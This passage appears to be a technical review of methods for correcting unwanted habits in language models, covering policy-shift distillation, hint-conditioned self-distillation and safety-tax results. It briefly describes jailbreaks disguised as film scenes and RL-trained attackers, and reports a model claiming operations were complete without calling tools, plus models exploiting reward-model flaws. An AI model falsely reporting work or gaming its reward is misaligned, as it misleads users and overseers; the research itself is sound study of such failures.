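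Two earlier methods, emulated fine-tuning (2023) and proxy-tuning (2024), also added a small model's policy shift to a larger model's probabilities. They did this during text generation without changing the large model's weights, so both small models had to run alongside it whenever it was used. Distillation puts the change into the large model's weights, so the small models don't have to run afterwards. Before training the large model, a developer could still use the older approach to generate text at several strengths of the shift and test the results.

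### Results on reasoning tasks

Feng and colleagues call their method Direct-OPD. Their main pair of small models was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They applied this pair's policy shift to three students, two of which already scored higher than JustRL-1.5B on both tests.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
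|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Using a small model to correct R1-Distill-7B raised its AIME 2024 score by 6.4 points, even though ordinary distillation from the same small model had made the larger model worse. A second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 10.7 points and R1-Distill-7B's by 4.9.

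Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build a teacher from three models. At each token, they take the original large model's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities), add the trained small model's logits, subtract the small model's logits from before training, and normalise the result. The large model then learns from this teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation. The large model was Qwen3-8B, and the trained small models were versions of Qwen3-4B trained on maths or code.

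| Average accuracy | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Large model before | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Small specialist | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Large model after copying the specialist | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Large model after the policy shift | 51.8% | 60.9% |

Only the student that learned from the policy shift outperformed its teacher in maths. It also did slightly better on a test of instruction following. Its score rose from 26.3% to 27.0%, while the score of the student that copied the maths specialist fell to 25.9%, though differences this small could easily be chance.

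The two small models don't have to be the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The student's maths score rose from 17.0% to 23.0% when Yu and colleagues used the difference between Qwen3-4B and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, and to 18.4% when they used the difference between one small model given a correct hint and the same model given a wrong one.

Bao and colleagues, a separate team, compared the two methods on 17 teacher-student pairs, ten of which had a teacher smaller than the student. The policy shift produced the higher peak in nine of those ten. Its advantage was largest with the smallest teacher, which scored 39.8%.

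| Student | Peak after copying the teacher | Peak after the policy shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 65.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 79.9% |

With larger teachers, the two methods came within about a point of each other. Passing the shift up through intermediate sizes didn't help. A chain of models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters reached 79.4%, just below the 79.9% from a single step.

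Two studies disagree about whether the small-model route can beat reinforcement learning on the large model itself. Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B directly for up to 1,500 steps, but got better results by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps and transferring its shift. In a second test, with Qwen3 models, the transfer only matched direct training. Bao and colleagues found that direct training beat every student taught by a smaller model. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached about 87% with direct training, seven points above the best result from the smallest teacher. Their problems were easier, which may have favoured direct training. They conclude that the attraction of a small teacher is that one can serve a whole family of models.

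### Reverse distillation

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) still trains the large model with reinforcement learning, but uses the small pair to speed up training. At each token, reinforcement learning produces a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower the logit of every possible next token. The method splits this gradient into a part along the small model's policy shift and a part at right angles to it, then multiplies the first part by 1 + k and leaves the second unchanged. If k is 1, parts of sizes 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.6 and 0.4.

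The method only multiplies updates that come from the reward, so the small model can't create an update where the reward calls for no change. If the reward favours the opposite of the small model's shift, the method amplifies that update too, which lets the large model move against the small one. It does so only gradually in early training, when such updates are less reliable.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter student needed 33–67% fewer updates than with GRPO to match its 4-billion-parameter teacher, and then kept improving. With four small specialist teachers, each for a different kind of puzzle, the student needed 55% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning on a mixture of the tasks, and it outperformed all four. The students also wrote more like models trained on the reward alone than like their small teachers.

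Correcting a habit this way would require the narrow reward model to score the large model's own responses throughout training. The large model could then learn to exploit the reward model's flaws directly, but other changes in the small model, such as a colder tone, would have less influence.

### When the policy shift misleads

All these methods compare probabilities token by token, so the small and large models need the same vocabulary. If one model splits "Great question" into two tokens and the other into four, the small model's ratios don't line up with the large model's possible next tokens. A developer will therefore probably choose a small model from the same family as the large one.

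The shift must also be meaningful on text the large model writes. Training may lower the probability a small model gives a token from one in a million to one in ten million. This gives the same log-ratio as a fall from 10% to 1%, but it may be an accident of training, because the text is unlike anything the small model would write. Feng and colleagues use the ratio only for the 16 tokens that the large model finds most probable at each point, and the KL term keeps the large model near its starting point.

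They also found that training on short responses worked best. With responses limited to 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two AIME tests after 40 steps. With a limit of 6,000, it moved further in the direction of the shift but scored only 45.6%. They suggest that the small models' ratios are large but unreliable late in a response. Training on short responses still changed the student's behaviour across responses of about 16,000 tokens. A developer correcting flattery would therefore probably lose little by training on short replies, but a call to a nonexistent tool at the end of a long task would be harder to correct.

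No single value of α worked for every pair. The size of the log-ratio depends on how strongly training changed the small model, and someone who has only the two checkpoints can't separate the reward from the β used in training. A developer who trained the small specialist knows both values, but training seldom reaches the ideal end point, so it would be safer to measure how far the odds of the habit fell. A high average reward during distillation is not a good sign, because it may mean that the large model has drifted into text on which the two small models disagree for no useful reason.

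Li and colleagues recommended fine-tuning the student on text the teacher wrote before ordinary distillation between poorly matched models. Bao and colleagues found that this harms the student when the teacher is much weaker. One pass over text from their smallest teacher lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score by 32 points, and ordinary on-policy distillation afterwards did not recover the loss. The policy shift makes this fine-tuning less necessary. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, students improved even when their most probable tokens overlapped little with the small teacher's.

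### From reasoning skills to unwanted habits

Feng and colleagues tested only maths. Yu and colleagues trained on maths and code, and Park and colleagues added logic puzzles and the use of visual tools. None of them tried to remove an unwanted behaviour, so the idea that a small model can correct one in a larger model is inferred from their results on transferring skills.

A habit may be easier to transfer than maths skill in one respect. A small model's limited ability restricts how much maths it can learn, which probably explains why Bao and colleagues' large students did better with direct training. Avoiding compliments takes much less ability, so a small model might reduce its flattery as thoroughly as a large one could. Its shift would then contain nearly all the change the developer wants.

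A habit may be harder to correct in another respect, because the small model has to show it before training. Reinforcement learning can only discourage responses that the model writes. A habit that arose from a reward used only on the large model, like the one behind the goblin metaphors, may be missing from the small model. The developer could first fine-tune the small model on examples of the habit, then use that version as μ₀.

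The two models may also flatter differently. A small one might write "Great question!", while a large one might treat a weak argument with undeserved respect. The shift would then suppress the crude flattery but not the subtle kind. The developer can check for this without any training by computing the log-ratio for a few hundred labelled responses from the large model and seeing whether it is lower for the flattering ones.

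### Where to spend scarce labels

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, argue for the opposite direction, from a larger model to smaller ones. They start from a shortage of labelled problems, whose answers a program can check. Scoring whole responses teaches a model little unless it sometimes finds a good answer, and strong models find more of them. Sang and colleagues would therefore use the labelled problems to train the strongest available teacher, then train smaller models from it by distillation, which gives a signal for every token.

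They tested this idea with three pairs of models. The teachers had 8, 70 and 32 billion parameters.

| How the student learned | Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Code, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the teacher before reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 55.4% | 87.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 75.9% | 59.8% | 87.9% |
| Distillation from the teacher after reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 62.1% | 91.2% |

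The order was the same each time. A larger teacher helped only after reinforcement learning, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The largest teacher also wasn't always the best. Using a teacher with 14 billion parameters instead of 8 billion brought Qwen3-1.7B to 78.6%. The authors recommend the smallest teacher that clearly outperforms the student.

These experiments all go from large models to small ones, so they don't contradict the evidence that a small model's policy shift can improve a large one. But they suggest that a developer with few labels gets less from each label when training a small model. This matters most for skills that a small model seldom shows, and less for a habit such as flattery, because the model already writes plenty of replies without it.

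In a narrow correction, the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, which can then score any number of responses from models of any size. Using a small specialist therefore doesn't require more labels. But the labelled responses should include many from the large model, because its form of the habit is the one that needs correcting.

### Counting the operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token in a forward pass, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates therefore takes about 10N operations: 2N to generate it, 2N to compute its probability under the reference model, and 6N to train on it. Scoring the text with a small reward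 model adds little to this total.

Distillation from a small model's policy shift requires the same 10N operations on the large model. It also requires a forward pass through each of the two small models, at 2n operations apiece, where n is the number of parameters in the small model. If direct reinforcement learning takes T tokens, training the small specialist takes t tokens and distillation takes D tokens, the small-model route uses less compute only if

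D × (10N + 4n) + t × 10n < T × 10N

The small-model route takes no less compute per large-model token than direct training, so it saves compute only by using fewer of those tokens. If the small model has a tenth of the large one's parameters and uses as many tokens as direct training would (t = T), distillation must use fewer than about 87% as many large-model tokens as direct training. If it uses the same number (D = T), the small-model route takes 14% more compute.

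The next table is based on the assumptions that distillation needs a tenth as many tokens as reinforcement learning and that reverse distillation needs half as many updates. Its unit is N × T operations.

| Route | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reward applied directly to the large model | 10 | none | 10 |
| Full-size specialist | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Small specialist and policy shift | 1 | 1.04 | 2.04 |
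| Small specialist and reverse distillation | 6.2 | none | 6.2 |
| Hint-conditioned teacher | none | 1 | 1 |

Changing the main reward signal also takes about 10N operations per token, but the developer has to use that compute on every prompt in the new run, including the many unrelated to the habit. A full-size specialist always takes more compute than applying the narrow reward directly, so saving compute is not a reason to choose one. The low figure for the hint-conditioned teacher holds only if distillation needs as few tokens there as elsewhere.

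Feng and colleagues' settings show that distillation can need far fewer tokens. Their 1,500-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model used 512 prompts per step and eight responses to each, or about 6.1 million responses. Distillation took 300 steps with 64 prompts and four responses to each, or 76,800 responses. It also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, compared with 16,384 in the small model's own reinforcement learning.

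### Measured costs

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time, because a model writes tokens one after another but can score a finished response all at once. Yu and colleagues' method should need about a third more operations per step than copying the small specialist, but a step took only 20% longer (1,043 seconds instead of 868) because writing the responses took up most of the time.

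Using a smaller model can also save less compute than its size suggests. In Feng and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Distillation added four hours on eight GPUs. If both training runs used 32 GPUs, training the small model and then distilling took about 5,150 GPU-hours, compared with about 10,240 for training the large model directly. This saved about half the compute, although the small model had only about a fifth as many parameters.

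Feng and colleagues also point out that four hours on eight GPUs brought Qwen3-1.7B to about the level that Polaris, another project, reached with at least a week of direct reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train JustRL-1.5B, which already existed, so it is fair only for a developer who can reuse a specialist instead of training one first.

The same caution applies to the compute figures that Thinking Machines Lab published for ordinary distillation, where the teacher is at least as capable as the student. The lab cites the Qwen team's results from training an 8-billion-parameter model at maths. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. If the developer first had to train a teacher of the same size by reinforcement learning, the total would be higher than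 for training the student that way directly.

In its own experiment, the lab raised a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It extrapolates from a run with 400,000 prompts that fine-tuning on text written by a teacher would have taken about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the compute if the teacher's text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write it.

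### Labels, tests and repeated use

For a single narrow correction, compute may cost less than human labelling. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model directly against a narrow reward model on 200,000 responses of 500 tokens each. At 10N operations per token, this takes 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 49 hours on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Under the table's assumptions, using a small specialist would cut this to about 10 hours. With either method, labelling 5,000 responses at a minute each takes 83 hours of human work. Even if slow text generation made computing take five times as long, the specialist would save about 200 GPU-hours, which is little for an organisation that trains models of this size.

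Any method that uses a narrow reward model needs labels to train it. A hint-conditioned teacher needs no labels for training, but the developer still needs some to measure whether the unwanted behaviour has gone. Removing a faulty term from the main reward signal also needs no new training labels, while retraining a general reward model may need thousands of preference pairs.

Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't damaged anything else, take about the same amount of work on every route, because the developer has to run them on the large model that people will use. A small specialist lets the developer find some problems early, such as curt answers or a learned habit of exploiting flaws in the narrow reward model, and retrain with little compute. The large model may still fail tests that the small one passes, because it applies the shift to different text.

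Using a small model saves more if the developer reuses the specialist. One specialist could correct five large models in a family, or successive versions of the same model, and the developer would repeat only the distillation and the tests for each one. Reuse works only if the models share a vocabulary and show the habit in much the same form, so the developer should check the log-ratio on labelled responses from each new model.

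## The case for correcting without a reward model

Before training a narrow reward model to correct flattery, a developer can try instructing the general model not to flatter users. If the model flatters less with that instruction in its prompt, it can already answer without flattery, and the developer can train it to match those responses when the instruction is absent. The developer could also leave the instruction in the prompt, but it would take up space in every conversation, and models tend to follow such instructions less reliably as more are added.

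When the student writes a token, the training signal is

signal = log π(y_t | x, h, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where h is the hint, an instruction that only the teacher receives. This is the same signal as in distillation from a specialist, except that both probabilities come from one model. Over a whole response, the signals add up to log(π(y | x, h) / π(y | x)), which takes the place of the narrow reward. A response scores well if the hint makes it more probable. The developer doesn't have to label data for a scorer or run reinforcement learning on a copy.

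*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a model to behave without a prompt as it had behaved with one, and called this context distillation. Recent versions train the student on its own text, and some run alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Composer 2.5

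Cursor used a hint-conditioned teacher to train Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* illustrates the method with a call to a tool that doesn't exist. One run of a coding agent can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. After one invalid call, the model gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on with valid calls, so the mistake barely changes the reward for the whole run.

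To correct the mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context of the faulty turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. It then computes the model's token probabilities for that turn with the hint included. The hint makes the nonexistent tool less probable and a valid one more probable. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those computed with it, for that turn only, while reinforcement learning on the whole run continues. Cursor also used the method on coding style and communication, but the announcement gives no figures for its effect.

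Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing detail. They work at Cursor and UC Berkeley, and Composer 2.5 used a version of their technique. The training minimises

L = L_RL + λ × Σ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, h_t) )

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, whose reward includes a term for each behaviour the developer wants. The sum runs only over turns that fail one of these criteria. For each such turn, s_t is everything that came before it and h_t is the hint. The weight on distillation is λ. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, because otherwise training could also shrink the divergence by teaching the model to ignore the hint. Once no turn fails, the sum is empty and only reinforcement learning remains, so the hint no longer affects the model.

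The goal of one experiment was to get a 30-billion-parameter coding model to use a new search tool argument, the number of lines to return. At first, the model never used it, even with an example in the prompt. Distillation with a hint inserted just before each faulty call taught the model the new format without making it worse at coding. The distillation signal fell to nearly zero as the errors disappeared.

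Frans and colleagues also recommend running the model with and without each hint before training, and keeping only the hints that raise the average score. For a habit such as flattery, this test needs only a few hundred responses and a way to judge them.

### The same idea as a replacement for rewards

The method resembles Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed for problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. With the feedback in its context, the same model then computes new probabilities for the tokens of its original attempt. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the new probabilities differed from the original ones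 mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Averaging the signals into a single number per response reduced the gain but still outperformed GRPO. The feedback therefore helped both because it contained more information than a score and because it showed which tokens were at fault.

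SDPO applies feedback to the whole response and can work without a numerical reward. Cursor's version places the hint at one turn, ignores the rest and keeps the reward. It is better suited to correcting a single habit because most of the response has nothing wrong with it.

In either method, the developer must decide whether the teacher keeps its original weights or changes along with the student. Suppose the hint lowers the rate of flattery from 20% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. With a fixed teacher, the student stops at 10%. If the teacher shares the student's weights and the hint always has the same effect on the odds, the teacher flatters 4.7% of the time once the student has reached 10%, and 2.1% once the student has reached 4.7%. The student can end up flattering much less often than the teacher did at the start. But any other effect of the hint, such as shorter or more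 cautious answers, compounds in the same way.

Hübotter and colleagues found that training was unstable when the teacher and student shared all their weights. Accuracy peaked at 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a fixed teacher and about 50% with teachers whose weights only partly followed the student's.

### Removing the cue instead of adding a hint

Some habits have a trigger in the prompt, and the developer can create a teacher by deleting it. On-Policy Consistency Training, a method from New York University, does this. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues published it in May 2026 in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The student receives a multiple-choice question and a user's claim that a particular wrong answer is correct. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives only the question. The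 student then learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation.

They trained three open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on about 14,000 such pairs. Before this training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average on questions outside the training data. The new method lowered this to 8.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to the clean questions lowered it only to 11.2%.

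The remaining 8.1% is an overestimate of the problem, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer when the user suggests nothing. Han and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate at which each model did this. After training, the difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of the remaining agreement with users was thus ordinary error, which this training can't correct because the teacher makes the same mistakes.

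The same method also worked against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a film. The teacher received the plain request, which it would refuse. Training used only 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions, and it cut the success rate of held-out jailbreaks from 32–38% across three models to at most 1%. Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well on these fixed attacks.

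The difference was clearer when another model was trained with reinforcement learning to attack each defended model. Its attacks succeeded on 0% and 1% of requests against the two Qwen models trained with the new method, compared with 12% and 4% against the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods resisted attacks about equally well, but the fine-tuned version refused far more harmless requests. The paper's summary figures for the fine-tuned models are inconsistent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

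Han and colleagues compared their method only with supervised versions of the same idea, not with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Their sycophancy test also has an unusually clean trigger, a cue that a developer can delete. When a model praises every essay, there is no such cue, so the teacher must be given a hint.

### A written policy as the hint

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an entire safety policy. A strong language model first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The student answers them without seeing the policy and learns from the teacher's probabilities. The developer doesn't have to write model answers or label preferences.

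Many of the generated requests teach the student nothing, because it already handles them correctly. The team therefore ranks each request by

score(x) = average log π(y_S | x) − average log π(y_T | x)

where y_S is the student's answer and y_T the teacher's, and the student computes both averages without the policy. A high score means that the policy leads to an answer the student would hardly ever give. Training on the highest-scoring requests instead of a random selection raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 74% to 88% on one benchmark and from 72% to 84% on another. A developer could use the same score to find the prompts on which a hint about flattery makes the most difference.

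PolicyAlign offers the most direct comparison with a reward model. Wu and colleagues also trained each model with GRPO, using a reward model that had the policy in its context. Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate across four benchmarks, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
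|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3%, 92.0% | 31.5%, 94.4% | 23.9%, 96.4% |
| Policy left in the prompt | 8.2%, 68.8% | 19.3%, 85.2% | 7.5%, 82.4% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 5.6%, 79.4% | 7.5%, 82.0% | 3.5%, 86.2% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7%, 90.0% | 7.0%, 88.8% | 3.0%, 90.4% |

PolicyAlign was less than a percentage point better than the reward model at stopping attacks, but its models answered 4 to 11 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The reward model covered a whole policy, so a narrow one might have had fewer side effects.

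The students also resisted attacks better than the original model with the policy in its prompt, which is essentially the teacher they started with. One likely reason is that the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, so the effect of the policy compounded. The students were probably willing to answer harmless requests because training used only harmful ones, so it never directly taught them the excessive caution that the policy produces on harmless requests. All the tests used single text prompts, and Wu and colleagues caution that a real policy may be too long or ambiguous to use directly.

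### When the model can't follow the hint

A hint can't teach the student a behaviour that it doesn't produce in the teacher. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) demonstrates this with arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher received a complete worked solution, the student learned to do up to 89% of its calculations in base 9. When the teacher received only the final answer, it kept calculating in base 10, and the student never did more than 4% of its calculations in base 9. The students here learned from text the teacher wrote, but on-policy training has the same limitation because its signal also comes from the teacher's probabilities.

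Small models are particularly likely to ignore hints or misunderstand them. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by first teaching a 4-billion-parameter coding model to heed reminders, using 2,000 examples. They then distilled from a teacher that received reminders after failed attempts, some for the whole task and some for a single turn. On 200 test tasks, errors such as ignoring a tool's output fell from 446 to 222. The model had also trained on 8,000 successful coding runs, so the reminders can't be credited with all of the improvement.

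The content of the hint matters too. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a customer service agent that invented a customer's details to look up an account and got the reply "user not found". Using only this reply as the hint focused the training signal mainly on the invented details. A hint that diagnosed the mistake focused it on the decision to use that tool, which was the real error. The paper reports that training with such diagnoses matched or outperformed GRPO while using an eighth as many runs.

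### When the hint leaks

A hint may contain information that the student won't have once deployed. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how models use such hints in the prompt. Given a list of the actions that solve a household task, models copied 71–89% of their actions from it word for word. In simulated customer service, a small model often told the customer that an operation was complete when it had not called any tool. In 116 of 130 such cases, its reply quoted an order number or price from the hint. A student trained by this teacher could learn to report work it had not done.

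*DemoPSD* (2026) cites a proof that the student can never fully match such a teacher, because

I(y_t; h | x, y_<t) > 0

The left side is the mutual information between the next token and the hint, or how much the hint reveals about that token beyond the information the student already has. The student can reduce the loss only by guessing the hint from the prompt. Early in training, the useful part of the signal dominates, but later the student increasingly learns to make these guesses.

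This objection hardly applies to most hints about habits. If the hint is always "Do not compliment the user", it doesn't vary between prompts, so the mutual information is zero. A list of available tools does vary, but the student normally has the same list earlier in its context. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of these methods, is consistent with this, concluding that a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. Luo and colleagues discard reminders that reveal the correct code for this reason.

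A constant hint can still leak in a more trivial way. If the teacher tends to acknowledge the instruction, for example by opening with "I'll skip the compliments", the student may learn to write that too. The developer can check the teacher's answers for such phrases before training.

### When the correction contradicts the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose a model reasons that it should call a tool named "find_file", which doesn't exist, and then calls it. The teacher, which has a list of the real tools in its context, gives "search" a higher probability than "find_file" where the model names the tool. If training changes only the tokens of the call, the model may learn to reason that it should call one tool and then call another, which would make its reasoning a worse guide to what it does.

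Frans and colleagues apply the loss to the reasoning in the faulty turn as well as to the call. They report that this helped stabilise training, with fewer oscillations in the model's behaviour. It doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the teacher computes its probabilities after text that the student has already written. If that text contains a long argument for the wrong tool, even a teacher with the hint may favour that tool. Hübotter and colleagues saw a related effect when they put the student's failed attempt into the teacher's prompt. The teacher then repeated the result of that attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't include the attempt.

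### Why search agents failed to learn

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) report the clearest failure of a hinted teacher in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model attempted each question five times. If any attempt succeeded, the teacher scored the others with a successful run as its hint.

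The teacher was often better than the student, but the student didn't learn from it. The student's success rate was close to zero for much of the training. It fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question, which the team calls decoding collapse. The number of usable hints also fell, since each one required a success. With five attempts per question, about 67% of questions produce at least one success if the success rate per attempt is 20%, but only about 10% do if it is 2%. Combining the method with GRPO didn't help, and performance still got worse during training.

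Stabilising the teacher by making it slowly follow the student raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 11.4% to 20.6%, but GRPO alone reached 34.8%. A separate 7-billion-parameter teacher gave steadier progress early in training. Adding a successful run to that teacher's prompt made the results worse.

The team thinks the method failed because a teacher shown a successful run behaves as if it had already found the evidence, while the student still has to search for it. This is a severe form of the leakage problem. Cursor's hints, by contrast, are short reminders, and Frans and colleagues combined them with reinforcement learning without any loss in coding performance. They also used a much larger model that had already learned to code with tools. The failure is therefore a strong reason not to use solutions as hints, but a weaker reason to doubt reminders about habits. *HindSearch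 (2026)* proposes a more selective version for search agents, which applies the hint only to failed runs and the loss only to the tokens of the searches.

### Would a plain penalty do as well?

A practitioner could object that finding the faulty turn is the hard part, and that a developer who can find it might as well penalise it. In their main experiment, which is relevant to this objection, Frans and colleagues trained the coding model to write in a style with seven features, each of which a judge could check. For six of the features, the table compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which apparently rewarded each feature, with the same training plus hints.

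| Feature | Before style training | Reinforcement learning | With hints as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution description | 70% | 96% | 95% |
| Bold text | 43% | 95% | 99% |
| Suggested work | 3% | 20% | 85% |
| Markdown table | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Commands run | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Approval | 0% | 0% | 55% |

The model solved 33% of the coding problems in all three cases. The hints made a large difference where the model almost never showed the desired behaviour, because without them reinforcement learning had no good examples to reinforce. They added almost nothing where the model already showed the behaviour fairly often.

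On this evidence, the objection is right about a habit such as flattery in 20% of replies. The other 80% provide plenty of good examples, so a penalty would probably work about as well as a hint. The objection is wrong about a compliment that opens 99% of replies, or a tool format that the model never uses.

A penalty also doesn't show the model what to write instead. Suppose the model calls one nonexistent tool 60% of the time, another 30% of the time and the right tool 10% of the time. An ideal penalty that removes only the first call raises the second to 75% and the right one to 25%. Later penalties would reduce the second call too, but a hint listing the available tools can make the right call more likely immediately.

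### When a narrow reward model is still needed

A developer can easily test whether a hint is enough. If the best hint lowers the rate of flattery only from 20% to 12%, a student with a fixed teacher will stop improving at about 12%. A hint can fall short when the model flatters in ways it doesn't identify as flattery, such as treating a weak argument with undeserved respect. Human labellers may recognise this, and a narrow reward model trained on their labels can give higher scores to replies that avoid it. Labellers can also settle hundreds of borderline cases that no short instruction could cover.

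Hints don't always remove the need for a scorer either. PolicyAlign and On-Policy Consistency Training apply the teacher to every response, but Cursor's method has to find the faulty turns. A program can do this for invalid tool calls, but style problems need a judge. Frans and colleagues also use the judge's verdicts as rewards, so the model could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A scorer's false alarms do much less harm if the developer uses it only to decide where to place hints. In the earlier example of a habit found in 2% of responses, 61% of the flagged responses were clean, and a penalty would have discouraged all of them. Training toward a hint-conditioned teacher would usually change the probability of a clean response only slightly. If the hint lowers the rate of flattery from 20% to 2% and raises all other replies in proportion, the signals for a clean reply add up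 to about +0.2, so a false alarm makes that reply slightly more probable. A narrow reward model that is too inaccurate to train against may therefore still be accurate enough to choose where the hints go.

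## Side effects on everything else the model does

Penalising flattery also changes a model's other behaviour a little, because the model uses the same weights to flatter, do arithmetic and give medical advice. Under ideal training, the penalty would change little besides flattery, since replies without flattery would stay as probable relative to each other as they were before. People who favour narrow correction expect the side effects to stay small in practice. Supporters of broader training argue that corrections spread anyway, so the developer should choose a target whose wider effects are good.

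A model trained not to flatter could get worse at unrelated skills such as maths or coding. It could also over-correct and stop praising essays that deserve praise, partly because the narrow reward model mistakes some deserved praise for flattery. The correction could also spread to other traits, making the model more honest in general, or just colder. A developer needs separate tests for lost capability, over-correction and spread, because a model can pass one and fail another.

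Most of the evidence on side effects comes from training models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal covers far more situations than a verbal tic does, so correcting a small habit probably causes less damage than training refusal.

### The safety tax

Safety training often makes models worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tax depends on the text a model learns from. They trained five reasoning models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways, using prompts from the same dataset.

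The first method, SafeChain, trains the model to imitate safe answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The second, ThinkSafe, trains it to imitate safe answers it wrote earlier, when instructed to refuse harmful requests. The third, OPSA, is the team's own method. It uses on-policy distillation from a teacher given a hint that encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The table gives averages over the five models.

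| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Training a model to imitate fixed text lowered its reasoning scores by about 3.5 points, even when the model had written the text itself. OPSA lowered them by only 0.4 points on average, although the smallest model lost 3.7. Four of the five models also refused fewer harmless requests with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. The fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 11.9% with OPSA and 4.6% with ThinkSafe.

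Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method spreads the training signal across a response. The teacher and the original model differ most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and the gap fades after about 30 tokens. On-policy distillation mainly changes those early tokens, whereas imitation trains the model on every token equally.

One study found a way to choose the hint before training, by measuring how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. In tests with three hints on each of three models, hints with higher rates produced safer students that did not refuse more harmless requests.

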